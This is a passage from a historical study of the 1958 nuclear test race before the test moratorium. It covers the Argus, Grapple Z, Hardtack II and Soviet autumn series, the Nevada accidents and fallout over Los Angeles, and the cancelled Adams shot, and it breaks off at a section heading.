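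The series produced useful results despite its failures. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) chose the design for a new heavy hydrogen bomb from the devices it had tested. It also cancelled a missile warhead, the XW-35, because another warhead already in production gave slightly more yield for the same weight. The AEC's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) lists these decisions alongside production delays of 22 percent in the same quarter, so a successful test did not immediately lead to a weapon.

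### Argus

Starbird discussed the end of Hardtack I with the commissioners on 14 August and suggested announcing only that the danger areas had closed, without stating that the operation was over. A secret part of the operation was still at sea.

Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at Livermore, had predicted that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would leave a belt of radiation around the Earth. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operation ARGUS* (2021) explains that such a belt was expected to weaken radio and radar signals and might also damage missile warheads passing through it. The theory therefore interested both people who hoped to stop Soviet missiles and people who worried that the Soviet Union might use the effect first.

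On 21 April, the Commission first discussed a test. General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department had already worked out a site in the South Atlantic, a method of launching and a date, about 1 September. Strauss saw the value of the data but pointed out that the United States could not then object if the Soviet Union tested weapons in international waters. Eisenhower approved the project on 1 May.

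The AEC kept the idea from Soviet scientists as well as the public. Before the Conference of Experts in July, the head of the American delegation asked permission to discuss the physics of Argus, but only if the Soviets already seemed to know about it.

A task force of nine ships and about 4,500 men carried out the Argus tests, according to the summary of the official account, *Operation ARGUS, 1958*. The USS Norton Sound launched three rockets with small nuclear warheads, the first on 27 August and the last on 6 September. All three warheads exploded after Eisenhower had offered a halt but before it was due to begin.

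Operation Argus took five months from the first idea to the first shot. *Operation Argus*, a short history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, attributes this speed to the halt. A working group of the president's science advisers recommended a test as soon as possible because testing in the atmosphere might have to stop that autumn. Argus is one of the clearest cases of a test brought forward. It was not on the January plan because officials had only just learned of the theory, and they had good reasons to test it whether or not a halt was coming. The halt explains why they did so in August 1958 rather than a year later. They had also set the planned date of about 1 September four months before anyone outside the government heard of the 31 October deadline.

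### Grapple Y and Grapple Z

Britain had much more left to do than the United States. It had tested its first successful large hydrogen bomb only in November 1957. On 28 April 1958, the day Hardtack I opened, Britain tested an improved bomb of about three megatons off Christmas Island. This test, named Grapple Y, was part of the unfinished series that Macmillan had mentioned when he complained about the Soviet announcement.

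Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, was not ready to stop testing after that. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told Strauss in May that Lloyd wanted more time to test smaller weapons, such as those below one megaton. Dulles had suggested to Lloyd that the powers first set up equipment to detect large explosions and deal with small ones later. Strauss thought this might be possible. Eisenhower's offer in August made no exception for smaller weapons, but by then Britain had another test series ready.

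Britain began Grapple Z on 22 August, the day of the offer to halt testing, and fired four shots at Christmas Island by 23 September. Two had yields of about 25 kilotons and two of about a megaton. The offer cannot have caused the series, because the British could not have prepared it overnight, but the expected halt may have influenced which tests they included.

American help also reduced what British designers had to learn by testing. Under a new agreement, the two countries exchanged weapon designs in Washington from 25 to 27 August and again in Albuquerque in mid-September. The Americans handed over blueprints and test information for several of their weapons, including the XW-47, the warhead for Polaris. In return, the British described their existing and planned bombs, including a 1,500-pound hydrogen weapon. At the Washington meeting they presented two small fission devices, one they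 had tested and one they were about to test.

The Americans were impressed. They concluded that British two-stage devices matched what they themselves had known in about 1954 or 1955, and that in some other areas the British had reached or passed the American level of 1956. They thought some features of British weapons might improve their own, though they did not want to adopt any complete British weapon. After the first meeting Britain invited the AEC to Christmas Island, and two men from Los Alamos watched one of the large September shots.

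The exchange probably made a halt easier for Britain to accept, because a country that can get a proven design from an ally has less need to test its own. The timing also suited Britain, since Grapple Z would have been over even if Eisenhower had kept to the earlier draft and started the halt on 1 October. Britain fired nothing more in the five weeks and more between its last shot and the later start date.

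## Operation Hardtack II: 37 tests in Nevada before 31 October

Britain conducted no more tests, but American crews in Nevada continued until the early afternoon of 30 October. In June the AEC had planned 14 tests for their series, Hardtack II, but it grew to 37 in seven weeks, nearly half of the American total for the year.

### A series that could be called off

The autumn series was first planned as a small underground one called Operation Millrace. According to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history of the Nevada site, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) trimmed its Pacific series in November 1957 partly by moving several very small shots into a Nevada tunnel. In January 1958 an AEC staff paper proposed about four underground weapons tests for the autumn and about ten safety tests for the whole year. Eisenhower deferred the autumn part of the year's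 plan.

Livermore also wanted a much larger underground shot, of 20 to 40 kilotons, as a step towards testing devices of 200 kilotons or more inside a mountain. In January Starbird thought this unwise because of international tension over the rate of testing, but by early March he was arguing for a shot of at least 40 kilotons that winter. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) attributes the change to the prospect of an agreement that allowed only underground tests and to the need for more data on how underground explosions shake the ground. Ogle knew the planning at first hand as a senior test official at Los Alamos and the scientific deputy of the Pacific task force in 1958.

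In June the American delegates to the Conference of Experts told Strauss that they urgently needed data from an explosion larger than Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton tunnel shot in 1957. Blanca, the largest shot of Hardtack II, eventually met this request. American negotiators later took the series' seismic records to the Geneva talks.

Strauss wrote to Eisenhower on 12 June asking him to approve Millrace. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed five small underground shots, one of them for a medium artillery shell, and about eight safety tests. The Department of Energy adds the shot of 20 to 40 kilotons, for a total of 14. Eisenhower approved the plan the next day but told Strauss not to treat the approval as final until Dulles agreed.

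Dulles and Strauss met on 17 June. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss*, Dulles (1958) noted that the underground tests would take place "probably during October". He agreed to them but did not want the plan to stop the United States from accepting a halt once the Pacific series was over. Strauss assured him that calling off the Nevada tests would cause no particular embarrassment or large waste of money.

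This statement was convenient for Strauss. Five days earlier he had told Eisenhower that crews were already digging tunnels and that preparations were growing every week. He had also called some of the shots extremely important and wanted the president to consider adding them to the Pacific series if Millrace did not go ahead. On 13 June Starbird had asked the laboratories whether they could finish by November regardless of cost, and they said they could. According to Ogle, by 18 June Eisenhower himself wanted the series to begin before Hardtack I ended. So there was already pressure to hurry two months before anyone announced a date.

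Los Alamos had planned only a few safety tests for the autumn. In June it also proposed some larger shots and began digging two 3,000-foot tunnels for them, but it stopped in July because the devices could not be ready before December. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, was in no great hurry to test. Ogle reports that in July Bradbury was not sure Los Alamos needed even nine shots in Trumpet, the series planned for the following spring. Los Alamos conducted nine weapons tests and nine safety tests in Hardtack II.

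### From 14 shots to 37

On 22 August, the day of Eisenhower's offer, Starbird telephoned the laboratories and the AEC's Albuquerque office to ask what they could fire in Nevada by 31 October. They answered the same day. Los Alamos said it could start safety tests within three weeks and listed low-yield devices that interested the military. It proposed to fire most of them in the open air by any means the crews could arrange. Edward Teller, Livermore's director, replied that his laboratory could finish its work underground.

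By the end of the day Starbird had put together a programme of up to nine small weapons tests and up to seven safety tests in Nevada, and probably one more shot at Enewetak. He also renamed the series from Millrace to the second phase of Hardtack, for what Ogle calls political reasons. Starbird told the laboratories to fire as many useful shots as they could by the deadline, and to postpone research, development and production where necessary. Los Alamos fired the first safety test three weeks later, on 12 September.

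The Enewetak shot, which Eisenhower cancelled on 27 August, would have tested the XW-38, a 3,000-pound missile warhead. The military called the shot a requirement in August 1958, but Ogle notes that the warhead entered the stockpile in 1961 or 1962 and was never tested. Its designers could draw on tests of other weapons.

McCone proposed the Nevada programme to Eisenhower in writing, and the president approved it on 29 August. Six of its nine weapons tests came from the June plan. The same day, McCone and McElroy publicly announced plans for about ten low-yield detonations.

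| Stage | Weapons tests | Safety tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved 13 June | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Approved 29 August | 9 | Up to 7 | Up to 16 |
| Site planning board, 9 September | Up to 11 | Several | Not fixed |
| Accelerated schedule | Not known | Not known | 32 |
| Fired by 30 October | 19 | 18 | 37 |

The figure of 32 comes from Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues (1982), in *Operation Hardtack II*, a Defense Department study of the troops who took part. They write that officials added six shots during the operation, for a total of 38, including Adams, which the AEC cancelled at the last minute. They date the schedule of 32 shots to the end of August, but the letter Eisenhower signed then included only 16. The schedule most likely dates from some weeks later, after the series had doubled.

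McCone had reserved the right to review the list, and by the Department of Energy's count he went back to the president five more times. Eisenhower approved the last changes on 29 October, the day before the final shots. Ogle remembers constant changes, new proposals from the Defense Department and requests to the White House. It is often impossible to tell whether an added shot came from the military or the laboratories. Eisenhower could have stopped the list from growing at any of these points, but he let it continue, as he had with Hardtack I in June.

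### The pace

Crews fired eight shots in September and 29 in October. (Shot dates here are in universal time, eight hours ahead of Pacific Standard Time.) The first 15 shots took 34 days, and the remaining 22 took 15 days. Crews fired 17 of those 22 in the last nine days.

Six of the eight September shots were safety tests. Los Alamos could begin these early because contractors had drilled 500-foot holes for it over the summer. Most of the weapons devices were not ready until October, and only two of the 19 weapons tests took place before then.

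The busiest days were 22 and 30 October, with four shots each. On 22 October the crews fired all four in just over ten hours. The schedule that Ponton and colleagues reproduce lists those shots on four successive days, from 19 to 22 October, but three of them slipped. Few shots slipped by more than three days, partly because the yields were small, even though firing safely often depended on wind and weather.

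The hurry also changed where the tests took place. In June the AEC had intended to fire everything underground, and in his August letter McCone still promised underground safety tests. But 15 of the 19 weapons tests took place on towers or under balloons, and only one of the nine safety tests fired after 14 October was in a hole. According to the Department of Energy, the testers were running out of places to put the devices. They set off some of them inside "Gravel Gerties", small surface buildings under large heaps of earth that were supposed to catch most of the radioactive material. The two laboratories sometimes traded firing sites to save time.

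The deadline worked against one purpose of the halt, reducing fallout, because crews could prepare balloons and short wooden towers faster than tunnels. But the whole series released only about 46 kilotons, less than one seven-hundredth of the energy of Hardtack I. Blanca, fired deep in a tunnel, accounted for 22 kilotons. Seven other shots yielded between 1.3 and 6 kilotons each, and the remaining 29 together released only about one kiloton.

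### What the shots tested

Hardtack II tested fewer weapon designs than the number of shots suggests. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) estimates that at most seven designs account for at least 29 of the 37 shots. The archive is a private website, and some of its identifications of the designs are guesses, but the yields it lists agree closely with the official ones.

Most of the work concerned a new kind of fission device with a sealed core. In older bombs, the crew kept the nuclear core apart from the explosive and inserted it only before use. The new weapons had the core permanently inside the explosive, which made them quicker to use but also made one-point safety much more important.

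A device that explodes readily when all its explosive goes off as intended is also more likely to give some yield when the explosive goes off at only one point. According to the archive, effective designs often proved unsafe, and changes that made them safer often led to a fizzle. The designers therefore had to test-fire each design in at least two ways, once to check that it was safe and once to check that it worked. If it failed either test, they might have to start over.

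The main weapons were these:

| Weapon | Intended use | Shots |
|---|---|---|
| XW-54 | Small, light warhead, developed at Los Alamos | About 12 |
| XW-47 | Warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, developed at Livermore | 10, all of its primary |
| XW-48 | Artillery shell | 3 |
| XW-51, Davy Crockett | Very small battlefield weapon weighing 16 kilograms | 2 |

Livermore also tested a warhead for shooting down missiles in a shot called Logan. It weighed less than 30 kilograms, yielded 5 kilotons and worked on the first attempt. Eight days later the laboratory set off a similar device on the ground to find the limits of its safety.

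The Defense Department also used the two Davy Crockett tests to study what such a small explosion would do to soldiers. For the first, Hamilton, researchers placed 500 pigs with radiation meters under their skin at various distances from the tower. They expected a yield of 20 to 50 tons but got 1.2 tons. The army still flew the pigs to a hospital in Washington. A second attempt two weeks later, Humboldt, yielded 7.8 tons, also less than expected.

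### Otero, Bernalillo, Luna and Colfax

The Los Alamos tests of the XW-54 best show how the designers learned, or failed to learn, under the deadline. The archive lists the device in most of these shots as "probably" the XW-54, or as similar to it.

| Date | Shot | Purpose | Expected yield | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Otero | Safety | 0 to 40 tons | 38 tons |
| 17 September | Bernalillo | Safety | 0 to 40 tons | 15 tons |
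| 21 September | Luna | Safety | 0 to 40 tons | 1.5 tons |
| 29 September | Mora | Full yield | 9 to 15 kilotons | 2 kilotons |
| 5 October | Colfax | Safety | 0 to 40 tons | 5.5 tons |
| 13 October | Lea | Full yield | 9 to 15 kilotons | 1.4 kilotons |
| 16 October | Dona Ana | Low-yield version | 50 to 80 tons | 37 tons |
| 22 October | Socorro | Full yield | 5 to 9 kilotons | 6 kilotons |
| 24 October | Catron | Safety | Not listed | 21 tons |
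| 26 October | De Baca | Full yield | Above 2.2 kilotons | 2.2 kilotons |
| 27 October | Chavez | Safety | 0 | 600 kilograms |
| 30 October | Santa Fe | Full yield | Above 1.3 kilotons | 1.3 kilotons |

Otero yielded 38 tons, about 19,000 times the two-kilogram limit, though the designers had allowed for up to 40 tons. They repeated the test five days later and again four days after that. The yield fell each time, which suggests that they were changing something, but the archive does not list the changes. Luna still yielded 1.5 tons, about 750 times the limit.

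Mora followed as the first attempt at full yield, and it fizzled. Colfax, a week later, was another safety test, and the unwanted yield rose again. Lea, the second attempt at full yield, fell even further short than Mora.

Socorro finally succeeded on 22 October with a yield of 6 kilotons, but it counted as a success partly because the designers had lowered their expectations. They had hoped for 9 to 15 kilotons from Mora and Lea. The next two safety tests, of similar devices, failed, and the last two attempts at full yield fell short again. Los Alamos had devoted a third of the series to this device, but it reached the halt with one version that had worked at full yield and none that had passed the safety test.

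A few more months might have helped. The first three shots were four and five days apart, which gave the laboratory time to measure a yield and make a small adjustment, but hardly enough to design and build something new. The designers still came closer to a safe weapon in six weeks, though not steadily, with the yield falling from 38 tons in Otero to 600 kilograms in Chavez.

### The Polaris primary

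Livermore had a similar but more urgent problem with the primary of the XW-47, because the Navy wanted Polaris early. In September the laboratory fired a safety test named Mercury, got a very slight yield and declared it a success. But on 14 October a related device, Neptune, yielded 115 tons, though its designers had expected at most 10. The tunnel lay only 100 feet from the side of the mesa, and the ground above it collapsed into a crater. Livermore quickly relabelled the shot a "nuclear cratering experiment" and published a technical report on it.

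The laboratory tested a second design for safety in Vesta on 17 October, and it also failed. On 22 October it tried the same type of device at full yield in Wrangell, which gave 115 tons instead of the expected 5 to 10 kilotons. Less than four hours later, too soon to use anything learned from Wrangell, it successfully tested another for safety in Oberon. That afternoon it fired Rushmore, a low-yield test of the earlier design, which also fizzled.

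The laboratory got a good result with Sanford, which yielded 4.9 kilotons on 26 October. Next it put the primary inside a mock-up of a complete hydrogen weapon. The first of these shots, Evans, yielded 55 tons instead of at least 2 kilotons. The second, Blanca, used an alternate primary 39 hours later and yielded 22 kilotons, slightly more than predicted. The crews must have had Blanca's device and tunnel ready before they fired Evans, so the failure of Evans contributed little or nothing to Blanca's success.

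A laboratory with only a few days left before a fixed deadline does better to build several versions of a device and fire them all, in the hope that one will work. With plenty of time, it could test one version, study the result and then build the next. Firing them all uses more shots, and the laboratory learns less about why a given version failed.

### What the speed did to quality

According to the remarks in the archive's table, seven of the 19 weapons tests fizzled and nine of the 18 safety tests failed, a total of 16 of the 37 shots. Other results were disappointing but not complete failures. Only six of the weapons tests clearly did as well as their designers had expected.

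All 14 American safety tests that exceeded the two-kilogram limit in 1958 took place in Hardtack II. The laboratories judged the results less strictly. They passed Valencia, a Los Alamos shot, at two tons, and Titania, the last shot of the series, at 200 kilograms.

Many shots repeated earlier tests that had failed. The archive explicitly labels Bernalillo and Luna as repeats of Otero, and Humboldt as a repeat of Hamilton. On a looser count, about 14 shots followed the failure of a similar device in the same kind of test. These repeats help explain why the series grew so much. In August, the planners had no reason to schedule the shots that Otero's later failure made necessary. Without a deadline, the designers would probably have wanted many of the same repeats, but they could have spread them over the following year.

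It is hard to tell how many of the failures the hurry caused. Several devices had already performed worse than expected in Hardtack I, before the date of the halt was public. The designers would have struggled to reconcile safety with yield even with more time. Hidalgo, a safety test on 5 October, used a device similar to the one that had failed in Coulomb-C. Los Alamos had had ten months to study that failure, but Hidalgo still yielded 77 tons.

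Air Force crews flew through the clouds of 28 of the shots to collect particles, from which the laboratories worked out the yield and efficiency of each device. Ogle thought that the Nevada shots did not take long to analyze, and that the large hydrogen devices tested that summer posed harder problems. He also says that neither laboratory had enough computing power in 1958 to make full use of its data. The hurry probably did the most harm by keeping designers from acting on their analysis. They could still find out what had gone wrong with a device fired in late October, but they could not fire a corrected one before the halt.

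The people who ran the tests were also worn out. On 28 October Starbird asked the laboratories what they could fire in the next three or six months if the Soviet Union kept testing and the halt fell through. Bradbury, who Ogle says "came close to rebellion", replied that it was time to stop for a while and take stock, whatever the politics, and named only a few shots that Los Alamos could manage if it had to. According to Ogle, most testers welcomed the halt because they had plenty of data and now had time to study it.

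Hardtack II had not solved the safety problem. During the halt, Los Alamos turned to hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists set off explosive around too little nuclear material to release significant fission energy. Thorn and Westervelt, in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, report that these experiments revealed one-point safety problems in some of the weapons of the time. The laboratory could not make some of the necessary design changes until after testing resumed in 1961.

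## Accidents, fallout and the cancelled Adams test in Nevada

During Hardtack II, a gas explosion in a tunnel injured three workers, and in the last week fallout drifted over Los Angeles and enraged its mayor. The rush may have contributed to both, but crews had little experience of testing underground, and an earlier Nevada test had sent fallout towards Los Angeles when there was no deadline. The deadline is more clearly the reason the United States cancelled Adams, its last planned test, which was important to the Polaris missile.

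### Tamalpais

On 8 October Livermore fired Tamalpais, a test of the XW-48 artillery shell, in a tunnel under Rainier Mesa. The device lay at the end of a hook-shaped passage 394 feet long, in an unusually large chamber lined with blocks of salt. The salt was for an experiment to prepare for Project Gnome, a planned peaceful nuclear explosion in a salt bed. The yield was 72 tons, below the 100 to 300 tons the designers expected.

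Even this small explosion badly contaminated the tunnels. Immediately afterwards, the radiation was about 50 roentgens an hour at the main entrance and about 10,000 an hour inside. A dose of roughly 500 roentgens is often fatal, and a person inside would have received that much in about three minutes.

Radiation from a fresh explosion falls quickly, and workers went back in the next day. Hydrogen had collected in the tunnel, and they accidentally set it off. The explosion injured three of them and did further damage. After everyone had left, hydrogen exploded a second time.

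They may have gone in so soon because they were in a hurry. Livermore needed the same group of tunnels for Evans, which it fired less than three weeks later. After Rainier, the 1957 tunnel shot, drillers waited two months before they started drilling down towards the blast site. According to the Department of Energy, they then worked slowly, partly because they feared drilling into something like a volcano. However, Livermore had fired only a few shots in tunnels before Tamalpais, and a crew with more time might also have missed the hydrogen. A longer wait would at least have left more time to air the tunnel and check it for gas.

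### Blanca

Livermore fired the 22-kiloton Blanca shot at 7 a.m. local time on 30 October, and radioactive material burst out through the face of the mesa, a type of leak testers call venting. The cloud was large enough to photograph in sequence as it spread.

Blanca was buried too shallow for its yield. The depth needed to contain an explosion grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. Rainier, at 1.7 kilotons, had vented nothing from 899 feet below the top of the mesa. Blanca was 13 times as powerful, so the same margin of safety would have required a depth of about 2,100 feet. Its actual depth was 835 or 987 feet, depending on the source. Even the less cautious rule that American testers later adopted, 400 feet multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons, would have required about 1,120 feet.

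The crews prepared Blanca quickly. *Notes from USAEC Meetings* records that in April Starbird expected an underground shot of about this size to be ready in January or February 1959, or in November 1958 if it had high priority. Livermore was ready even earlier. With three more months it might have dug deeper or sealed the tunnel better, but there is no direct evidence that it chose the depth to save time.

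Venting also continued long after the rush. Los Alamos National Laboratory's short history of the series, *Hardtack II*, reports that two of three safety tests in tunnels also vented, and that the problem "was never fully resolved". Blanca's leak was probably due more to inexperience and the difficulty of containing underground explosions than to the deadline.

Blanca's leak was also small compared with what the open-air shots released. Estimates put it at about 500 curies, a unit of radioactivity, compared with about a million for Socorro, a balloon shot with roughly a quarter of Blanca's energy. Moving shots from tunnels to balloons, partly to save time, therefore put far more radioactivity into the air than Blanca's failure did.

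### Fallout over Los Angeles

Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) drew air through filters every day and measured the radioactivity on the filters. Their results appear in Dunning (1959), *Fallout from Nuclear Tests at the Nevada Test Site*, a paper an AEC radiation specialist prepared for Congress. The figures below are in picocuries (trillionths of a curie) per cubic metre of air, measured four hours after the scientists removed each filter.

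| Date | Radioactivity in the air |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 October | 4 to 10 |
| 23 October | 50 |
| 27 October | 13 |
| 28 October | 50 |
| 29 October | 87 |
| 30 October | 700 |
| 1 November | 38 |
| 3 November | 370 |
| 10 November | 29 |

The peak was about 100 times UCLA's usual reading. Dunning gives a normal level of 1 to 2 picocuries, which would make the peak at least 350 times normal. UCLA's readings for early October were several times higher than Dunning's level because they were counted in the same way as the peak and included short-lived natural radioactivity. The city health department, using its own filters, recorded 920 picocuries for the day of the peak, even after letting the filter stand for 24 hours.

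Dunning blames the peak mainly on the shots of 29 October, which in local time included Santa Fe, a 1.3-kiloton balloon shot fired at seven in the evening. Readings on a radiation recorder at UCLA had started to climb at 4:20 that afternoon, so earlier shots must have contributed too. Blanca cannot have caused the peak, because the city removed its most radioactive filter at 7:40 the next morning, only 40 minutes after Blanca went off more than 200 miles away.

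The second peak, on 3 November, came four days after the last American shot. According to Dunning, the contaminated air had passed out to sea and then returned, and a layer of warmer air above had trapped it over the city. He adds that some of the material was older, from previous Nevada shots, Soviet tests or both.

#### The public reaction

George Uhl, the Los Angeles health officer, watched the readings rise for three days before telling the mayor, Norris Poulson. Poulson telephoned Willard Libby, the AEC commissioner, in Washington, who said that the level was not dangerous and that the tests were almost over. Time's *Fallout in Los Angeles* reports that when the newspapers found out, one ran the headline "ATOM FALLOUT RISE HERE SETS OFF PANIC", and worried residents telephoned city offices, newspapers and television studios. A nuclear medicine expert at UCLA said that nobody was in danger,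 but Paul Saltman, a biochemist at the University of Southern California, did not think the public should feel relieved.

Then Poulson learned that the AEC hoped to fire one more shot the following night. "We don't like to be talked to like children!" he said, and he warned of repercussions if the AEC went ahead.

The Department of Energy describes the city as in "near panic", but Time wrote that residents took the news remarkably calmly, given the headlines. The panic may have been mostly limited to the newspapers and the mayor's office.

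Libby was right about the size of the dose. Dunning estimates that people's lungs received a few millirems of radiation from fallout during the worst week, compared with about 25 from natural radioactivity in the air. Fallout on the ground gave them at most the dose a person receives from natural sources in a day or two. Lettuce, spinach and celery from southern California were measurably radioactive, but the first five samples contained no more strontium-90, the isotope that worried people most, than food from elsewhere. Dunning worked for the agency that had carried out the tests, but the measurements came largely from the university and the city.

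Dunning puts the highest reading recorded in the continental United States outside the test grounds at St. George, Utah, in May 1953, with an estimated lung dose of about 230 millirems. Time had wrongly suggested that the Los Angeles reading might be the highest.

#### Whether the rush was to blame

Fallout from Nevada had reached Los Angeles before. In December 1957, when the crews faced no deadline, the cloud from the safety test Coulomb-C drifted south-west. Construction workers at the test site had to take cover, and very low radiation readings in Los Angeles caused some public concern.

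The wind affected fallout in Los Angeles more than the number of shots did. Crews fired 12 shots between 1 and 20 October, and radiation readings at UCLA barely changed. In the last nine days they fired 17, and the wind carried some of the debris towards Los Angeles. On a slower schedule, they could have waited for a better wind. The rush probably made the fallout episode more likely and more intense, but a single badly timed shot could have caused a smaller one in any year.

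Hardtack II as a whole exposed people much less than the 1957 Nevada tests, despite the hurry, because its shots were much smaller. The Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that the series released about five percent as much radioactive iodine as the 1957 tests, and puts the odds at about 20 to 1 against even one extra case of cancer from it. Among the places near the test site in Dunning's tables, the highest estimated exposure from Hardtack II was 0.8 roentgens, at one ranch. The 1957 tests had exposed another ranch to 6.6 roentgens.

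### Why Adams mattered

By midday on 30 October, Livermore had two partial solutions for the Polaris warhead. In Blanca, it had fired a mock-up of the complete warhead and got the yield it wanted, but it had not shown that the primary was one-point safe. In Titania, a few hours later, it had tested a primary with less nuclear material and judged it safe despite a slight yield, but it had not shown that this primary could set off a hydrogen weapon.

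Adams was to be another mock-up of the warhead, fired from a balloon that afternoon. Censors removed the description of the device from the AEC's minutes, but it most likely contained the primary that had just passed the safety test. If it worked, Livermore would have a primary that was both safe and effective.

Adams might well have failed. Three of Livermore's five earlier yield tests of Polaris primaries in the series had fizzled. One of them, Rushmore, used the same basic design as Titania, and removing nuclear material usually makes a good yield harder to achieve. But the designers would have learned something before the halt even from a fizzle.

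### The last night

Crews armed Adams and raised it under its balloon, but that afternoon forecasters expected the blast to cause damage in Las Vegas, so Starbird postponed the shot.

At 11 p.m. the weather seemed to have cleared. The crews set off conventional explosives to check how the blast would travel, and the result indicated that they could safely fire Adams. They scheduled it for 11:30, and Starbird approved. Then the weather changed again, and the earliest possible time became 2 a.m.

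Starbird consulted State Department officials, who told him that the Geneva talks would open at nine that morning, Washington time. He decided that a test so close to the opening would do too much political and psychological harm, and he cancelled it. Shortly after midnight the crew lowered and disarmed the device.

The cancellation must have happened in the night of 30 to 31 October, because Starbird described it to the commissioners at their meeting on 31 October. Several histories put these events a day later. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Adams hung from its balloon throughout the day and night of 31 October, and the Department of Energy also gives that date for the planned shot.

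Accounts also differ on the weather. Time blamed high winds, while the AEC's minutes and the Department of Energy mention the danger to Las Vegas. Both can be true, because winds high in the atmosphere can bend a blast wave back down to the ground far from the explosion. The danger was probably greater with Adams than with the earlier balloon shots, none of which yielded more than 6 kilotons. If Adams was meant to match Blanca's yield, it would have released more than the 18.5 kilotons from all the open-air shots of the series combined.

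Without a deadline, the crew would have waited for better weather, as they had with earlier shots. Adams is therefore a much clearer example of a problem caused by the deadline than Tamalpais, Blanca or the Los Angeles fallout.

On a strict reading, though, the halt did not yet forbid the test, because Eisenhower had promised to stop testing when the negotiations began. If the crew's times were Nevada times, a shot at two in the morning would have come four hours before the talks opened. Starbird still gave up the test because he expected other countries to judge it by its timing.

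He told the commissioners that because Polaris needed the test so much, there would "always be a question" about whether he should have let the crew fire it. But he believed that the other considerations were "of overriding importance", and the commissioners agreed unanimously. Poulson's protest may also have influenced the decision, but the published notes of the meeting mention only Geneva. The AEC had asked for more tests all year, but it kept to the deadline knowing that this might harm the development of a major weapon.

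### The Polaris warhead after the halt

Polaris was one of several programmes with unfinished safety work. After studying the results of Hardtack II, designers concluded that four weapon systems, already in the stockpile or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe. The military stopped production in several cases and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. In early 1960, after Eisenhower had ruled that hydronuclear experiments were not weapon tests, Los Alamos began a series of 35. The largest released fission energy equivalent to less than half a pound of explosive. The experiments could help show whether a weapon was safe, but not whether it would give its full yield.

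The Navy wanted the Polaris warhead, by then called the W47, in service before testing was likely to resume, so Livermore used a mechanical safety device. Workers folded a wire containing neutron-absorbing material into the hollow core of the primary, where it would stop a chain reaction if the explosive went off by accident. A small motor pulled the wire out when the warhead was armed. Engineers could test the motor and wire on the ground, but during the halt they could not explode a complete warhead fitted with them. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with warheads that had not been tested this way.

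In May 1962, after testing had resumed, the submarine Ethan Allen launched a Polaris missile with a live warhead over the Pacific, and the warhead exploded as planned. But one success was little evidence that warheads would work after years in storage. Engineers later found that the wire became brittle with age and could break or jam as the motor pulled it out, leaving enough inside to make the warhead a dud. By one estimate from the mid-1960s, up to three quarters of one version of the warhead would have failed. Livermore had to rebuild the primaries.

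The halt was only partly responsible. Once testing resumed, Livermore had several years to develop a primary that did not need the wire. Adams could not have revealed the fault, since the wire failed only after ageing, but if the test had succeeded, Livermore might never have needed the wire.

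## The Soviet tests of 30 September to 25 October 1958

Soviet crews were dropping hydrogen bombs over the Arctic while American crews fired small devices in Nevada. The Soviets fired 19 shots in 26 days, about half as many as the Americans fired in Hardtack II, but released about 280 times as much energy. Soviet leaders had announced in March that they would stop testing, and when they resumed, they knew the Americans and British intended to stop on 31 October. They said publicly that they were only responding to Western tests. At least one of their leading weapons designers thought the tests were a mistake.

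### Nineteen shots at Novaya Zemlya

In the spring Soviet crews had fired nearly all their smaller devices at Semipalatinsk. This time they fired everything at Novaya Zemlya.

| Date | Yield | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 1.2 megatons | Warhead for the R-12 missile |
| 30 September | 900 kilotons | Warhead for the R-12 missile |
| 2 October | 290 kilotons | Weapon development (hydrogen bomb) |
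| 2 October | 40 kilotons (doubtful) | Basic research |
| 4 October | 9 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 5 October | 15 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 6 October | 5.5 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 10 October | 68 kilotons | Weapon development (hydrogen bomb) |
| 12 October | 1.5 megatons | Warhead for the R-13 missile |
| 15 October | 1.5 megatons | Warhead for the R-13 missile |
| 18 October | 2.9 megatons | Warhead for the R-7 missile |
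| 19 October | 40 kilotons (doubtful) | Basic research |
| 19 October | Under 1 ton | Weapon development |
| 20 October | 440 kilotons | Weapon development (hydrogen bomb) |
| 21 October | 2 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 22 October | 2.8 megatons | Warhead for the R-7 missile |
| 24 October | 1 megaton | Warhead for the R-12 missile |
| 25 October | 190 kilotons | Weapon development (hydrogen bomb) |
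| 25 October | 50 tons | Basic research |

The yields add up to 12.9 megatons, nearly four times the total for January to March. The two 40-kiloton figures are doubtful because a basic research shot on 14 March has the same figure, so it may be a rough value or an upper limit rather than a measurement. The shot of 19 October was reportedly a fizzle, and Sands and colleagues list it as small. The total would still be about 12.8 megatons if the two shots listed at 40 kilotons had released no energy. Sands and colleagues also list a possible shot on 20 September, but later lists leave it out.

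Seven of the shots tested missile warheads and released more than nine tenths of the series' total energy. The two largest tested warheads for the R-7, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, a version of which had launched Sputnik a year earlier. Aircraft dropped at least 15 of the 19 devices, including all seven missile warheads, so the tests could show whether a warhead exploded properly but not whether it would survive a flight on its missile.

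Soviet designers had already tested the R-12 and R-13 warheads earlier that year. The R-13 warhead yielded 1.5 megatons in February and again in both October tests, so the designers were probably confirming or refining it rather than trying to make it more powerful. The R-12 warhead yielded 860 and 650 kilotons in the spring and somewhat more in the autumn.

The crews fired seven shots in the first week, three in the next 11 days, and nine in the last eight days. On 30 September they fired two R-12 warheads about two hours apart. Designers could not have used the result of the first to change the second, just as Livermore could not use the result of Evans to improve Blanca. But the designers had more than three weeks to study both results before the crews fired the third R-12 warhead.

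The contrast with Nevada is partly due to geography. American crews had already fired their large devices in the Pacific that summer during Hardtack I, which released nearly three times as much energy as the Soviet autumn series. This left mostly small weapons, primaries and safety tests for Nevada. Soviet crews could fire devices of every size at Novaya Zemlya.

#### What the Americans could measure

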